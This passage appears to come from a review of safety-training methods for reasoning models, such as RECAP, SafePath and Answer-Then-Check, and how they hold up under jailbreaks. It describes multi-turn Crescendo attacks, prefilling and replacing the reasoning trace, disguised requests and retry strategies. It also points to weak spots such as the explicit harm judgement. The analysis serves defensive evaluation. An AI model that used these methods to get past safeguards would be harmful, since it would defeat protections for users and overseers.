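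Their GCG and JailbreakChat tests are even weaker evidence. AltTrain kept the rates under both attacks to 7% or less on these four models, but GCG had no effect on the untrained models. The untrained R1-7B fulfilled 76 of 100 requests under GCG and 78 of the same 100 without it. JailbreakChat's prompts made a clear difference only on R1-8B. When an attack doesn't work on the untrained model, a low rate after training shows only how the trained model handles plain requests.

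### Several turns

In Crescendo, an attacking model works towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation. In and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker, with up to eight turns for each of ten tasks, against four sizes of model. An attack counted as a success if any reply fulfilled the harmful request. Over 40 conversations for each condition, the success rate was 52.5% for the untrained models, 32.5% after SafeChain, 22.5% after STAR-1 and 15% after AltTrain.

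STAR-1 failed in nine conversations and AltTrain in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference also reverses with model size. On the 7B and 8B models, STAR-1 resisted every attack, while AltTrain failed three times. All nine of STAR-1's failures were on the 14B and 32B models, where AltTrain failed three times.

Several of the tasks are hardly harmful, including a profane rant about inflation, a story with a knife fight, a sex scene and a blog post about a politician's cognitive decline. In the 24 conversations that remain without those four, the attacks succeeded 14 times on the untrained models, nine times after SafeChain, and four times each after STAR-1 and AltTrain. STAR-1 and AltTrain therefore both help against a patient attacker, but this test cannot show which helps more.

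### Attacks on the trace

The prefilling attack on SafePath begins the reasoning trace with a sentence that commits the model to helping, where the safety sentence would go. Jeung and colleagues used 1,000 BeaverTails requests, as in their test without an attack, so the results are comparable if the same judge scored both.

| Model | No attack (%) | Prefilling (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B, unchanged | 41.4 | 26.2 |
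| R1-7B, trained SafePath | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| R1-8B, unchanged | 36.2 | 18.1 |
| R1-8B, trained SafePath | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The attack made the unchanged models safer, so it was a poor attack. It still raised the trained models' rates, and SafePath's lead on R1-7B shrank from 28.7 points to 7.6. A trained opening seems to lose much of its value when someone else writes the opening, and a more effective attack might reduce that value further.

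Peng and colleagues used a stronger method, making other models continue from the first 200 words of traces that R1-1.5B, the least safe R1 model, wrote for StrongReject requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 27.8% to 64.9% for R1-32B and from 4.8% to 23.3% for a thinking version of Qwen3-4B. Openings from R1-32B's traces had the opposite effect on weaker models, cutting R1-7B's rate from 64.1% to 36.4%. Because only the trace changed, this is direct evidence that an unsafe trace helps cause an unsafe answer.

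Such attacks matter most for models with downloadable weights. Peng and colleagues write that commercial services also widely support prefilling the trace, but the documentation they cite is about prefilling the response.

### Training a model to recover

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains a model to recover from a bad opening. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each request and training makes the better ones more likely. For half of the prompts about safety, the trace starts with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model. The flawed reasoning leans towards compliance if the request is harmful and towards refusal if it is harmless. A response gets a high reward R only if its final answer is right, so the model has to abandon the opening it was given. Each response i in a group is scored relative to the others:

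Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

Training makes that response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Only the tokens after the supplied opening count toward the update, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed reasoning itself.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from R1-8B. "Standard RL" is the same training without the flawed openings.

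| Training | StrongReject | StrongReject, unsafe opening | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.2 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| STAR-1 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 24.5 |
| Standard RL | 3.2 | 20.8 | 27.1 |
| RECAP | 0.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 |

RECAP's advantage over standard RL is small on plain requests and large when the reasoning trace starts with flawed reasoning. The advantage also holds on WildJailbreak, which leaves the trace unaltered. That result is more convincing than SafePath's or AltTrain's because RECAP's harmful training prompts come from BeaverTails rather than WildJailbreak. After RECAP training, the model also answered slightly more of XSTest's safe questions.

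When Peng and colleagues supplied safe openings during training, the model ended up less safe than with no openings, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing text that was already safe. Supplying flawed openings for every harmful prompt worked less well than supplying them for half, because the model then got no practice at starting safely by itself.

RECAP was also tested against two attacks designed to defeat it. One replaces the entire trace with unsafe reasoning, so the model can only write the answer. With RECAP, 1.9% of R1-8B's answers and 3.5% of R1-14B's were unsafe, compared with 29.7% and 26.5% with standard RL. The other attack supplies a flawed opening, lets the model respond, then tells it to start over and supplies the opening again. RECAP's safety score was 98.72% after one round, 98.08% after two and 97.44% after three.

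On StrongReject's 313 requests, RECAP's scores correspond to four, six and eight unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues say that the decline levels off with more rounds. That holds for standard RL, whose unsafe answers rose from 65 to 93 and then 95. RECAP's rose by two each time, and three rounds are too few to tell where the increase would stop.

RECAP is weaker against attacks on the prompt. Under ReNeLLM, GCG and three versions of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, 12% to 21% of the RECAP-trained R1-8B's answers were unsafe. That is far below the untrained model's 70% to 84%, but several times the trained model's rate under attacks on the trace. A model that can recover from bad reasoning evidently may still fail to recognise a disguised request.

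### Checking after drafting or reasoning

Cao and colleagues argue that the best time to spot a disguised request is after the model has begun to answer it, because the harm that the prompt conceals becomes obvious in the answer. Their format, Answer-Then-Check, has three parts:

1. The model writes a short summary of the answer it would give, even if that answer is harmful.
2. It checks the summary against safety policies.
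3. It gives the full answer or refuses.

Users see only the last part. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on about 80,000 such examples. The table shows how often (in %) Llama Guard classified the Llama model's answers to StrongReject requests as unsafe under three attacks. Each attack was optimised against the model being tested.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | TAP | ReNeLLM |
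| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 73.8 | 57.5 | 33.9 |
| Unchanged, with a Llama Guard filter | 49.2 | 34.2 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on WildJailbreak | 67.1 | 39.6 | 32.3 |
| Answer-Then-Check, fine-tuned | 30.4 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The training set includes WildJailbreak and PAIR prompts, so the TAP and ReNeLLM columns are the fairer test. The Answer-Then-Check format also adds a benefit beyond that of the data. A model trained on only 63,000 WildJailbreak examples in this format did better against several attacks than one given ordinary fine-tuning on all 262,000.

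The reinforcement learning results are the strongest in the table, but they are weak evidence that drafting a harmful answer and then checking it works. The reward also favoured safe drafts, and Cao and colleagues report that the drafts became safe, which left little for the check to catch. The measured harm depends a good deal on the judge. For the fine-tuned version under PAIR, Llama Guard flagged 30.4% of answers, while the HarmBench classifier flagged 9.9%. Both starting models were ordinary chat models, so the method still needs to be tested on a model that already produces long reasoning traces.

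Miao and colleagues placed the safety check after the reasoning trace and before the answer. They gave R1-8B its own traces from successful attacks and asked it to look for safety problems. It identified the risk in 82% of the AdvBench cases but only 45% of the WildJailbreak ones, so disguising a harmful request still helps it escape detection, even when the model can read its own reasoning.

The Safe Trigger method trains the model to add a tagged block after the trace when a request looks risky. In this block, the model assesses the request, reviews whether it took the risk seriously in the trace, and gives guidance for the answer. Training starts with 30,000 examples that the model wrote itself. It then uses pairs of better and worse responses to WildJailbreak prompts to make the better ones more likely.

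| R1-8B with | WildJailbreak (%) | Many-shot (%) | PAP (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAR-1 | 39.2 | 54 | 14 |
| SafePath, trained | 16.7 | 58 | 2 |
| Safe Trigger | 17.8 | 8 | 2 |

Safe Trigger's advantage is clearest on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts. On Qwen3-8B, SafePath raised the success rate of this attack from 8% to 18%, while Safe Trigger lowered it to 2%. These percentages come in steps of two, so the test probably used about 50 prompts. The WildJailbreak comparison gives Safe Trigger an advantage because it was trained on jailbreak prompts from that dataset, with 10,000 used in the first stage and a selection from 20,000 more in the second.

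Late reminders did poorly in the experiments on inserted cues, but late checks work here, probably because these models were trained to change course at that point.

### Success on average and success in any attempt

Nearly all the rates above are averages over single attempts, but an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

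1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. In general, if request i succeeds with probability pᵢ and there are n requests, the two measures are

average success = (1/n) ∑ᵢ pᵢ

success in any of N attempts = (1/n) ∑ᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

The same average can therefore go with very different risks.

| Invented case with 100 requests | Average success | Success in any of 20 attempts |
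| --- | --- | --- |
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 64% |
| 10 succeed half the time, 90 never do | 5% | 10% |
| 5 always succeed, 95 never do | 5% | 5% |

For a given average rate of unsafe outputs, the risk from repeated attempts is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. It is lowest when some requests always fail and the rest never do, and real models fall between these extremes. In Jiang and colleagues' ZeroThink test of R1-7B on WildJailbreak, 10.8% of single outputs were unsafe, and 16% of a smaller set of prompts produced at least one unsafe output in five tries. If every try had carried the same independent 10.8% risk, that figure would have been 44%. Failures were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, but retrying still helped the attacker.

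Many papers cannot measure whether an attack that fails once would succeed on another try, because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives the same response every time. The main results from In and colleagues also come from greedy decoding. When they switched to random sampling and averaged five runs, PAIR's success rate against AltTrain rose from 4.7% to 12.2% on R1-8B and from 23.4% to 31.9% on R1-7B. The share of requests that succeeded in at least one run would be more useful to a defender than the published average.

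Fu and colleagues, whose May 2026 study trains a model on its own responses, also use greedy decoding for their main harm figures. They test their five models separately under adaptive jailbreaks and report that the training improves robustness to these too. An adaptive attack changes the prompt between attempts, so it tests something different from resending the same prompt. A full evaluation would report both, along with the number of attempts allowed.

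That number can greatly change the result. PAIR's 26.3% success rate against SafePath on R1-8B counts a success in any of three rounds, and the paper that introduced PAIR has "twenty queries" in its title. If every request had the same independent chance of succeeding in each round, 26.3% after three rounds would become 87% after 20. Some requests are harder than others, which would lower the figure, but PAIR also revises its prompt after each failure, which could raise it.

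### Attackers who know the format

PAIR and TAP use the model's replies to improve a prompt, but unlike an attacker who has read the paper, they have no information about how the defence works. The table shows the strongest attacks each method was tested against in these studies, and whether anyone attacked the format itself.

| Method | Most demanding attacks | Aimed at the format? |
| --- | --- | --- |
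| SafePath, inserted | GCG | No |
| SafeToken | GCG | No |
| Safe Trigger | Many-shot, PAP | No |
| STAR-1 | Crescendo, unsafe openings | No |
| AltTrain | Crescendo | No |
| Answer-Then-Check | PAIR, TAP, prefilling | No |
| SafePath, trained | PAIR, prefilling | Partly |
| RECAP | Whole-trace replacement, repeated resets | Yes |

SafePath is rated "partly" because prefilling replaces its safety sentence, although Jeung and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang placed a safety cue in the user's message and also tested it only against existing jailbreaks, which were not designed to counter it.

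RECAP is the only method here whose developers designed attacks around how it works. But those attacks used flawed reasoning that R1-1.5B had generated normally. An attacker could instead search for the text that RECAP is worst at recovering from, much as PAIR searches for prompts.

The most obvious gap in testing is in AltTrain, Safe Trigger and Answer-Then-Check, where the model writes an explicit judgement of harm and its answer is supposed to follow from it. An attacker who knows this can target that single step. AltTrain's published failures include a request that the model wrongly judged harmless and then answered, which suggests that corrupting the judgement would be enough. Optimising prompts to flip the judgement, and reporting how often it flips, would be a much harder test than any these methods have faced.
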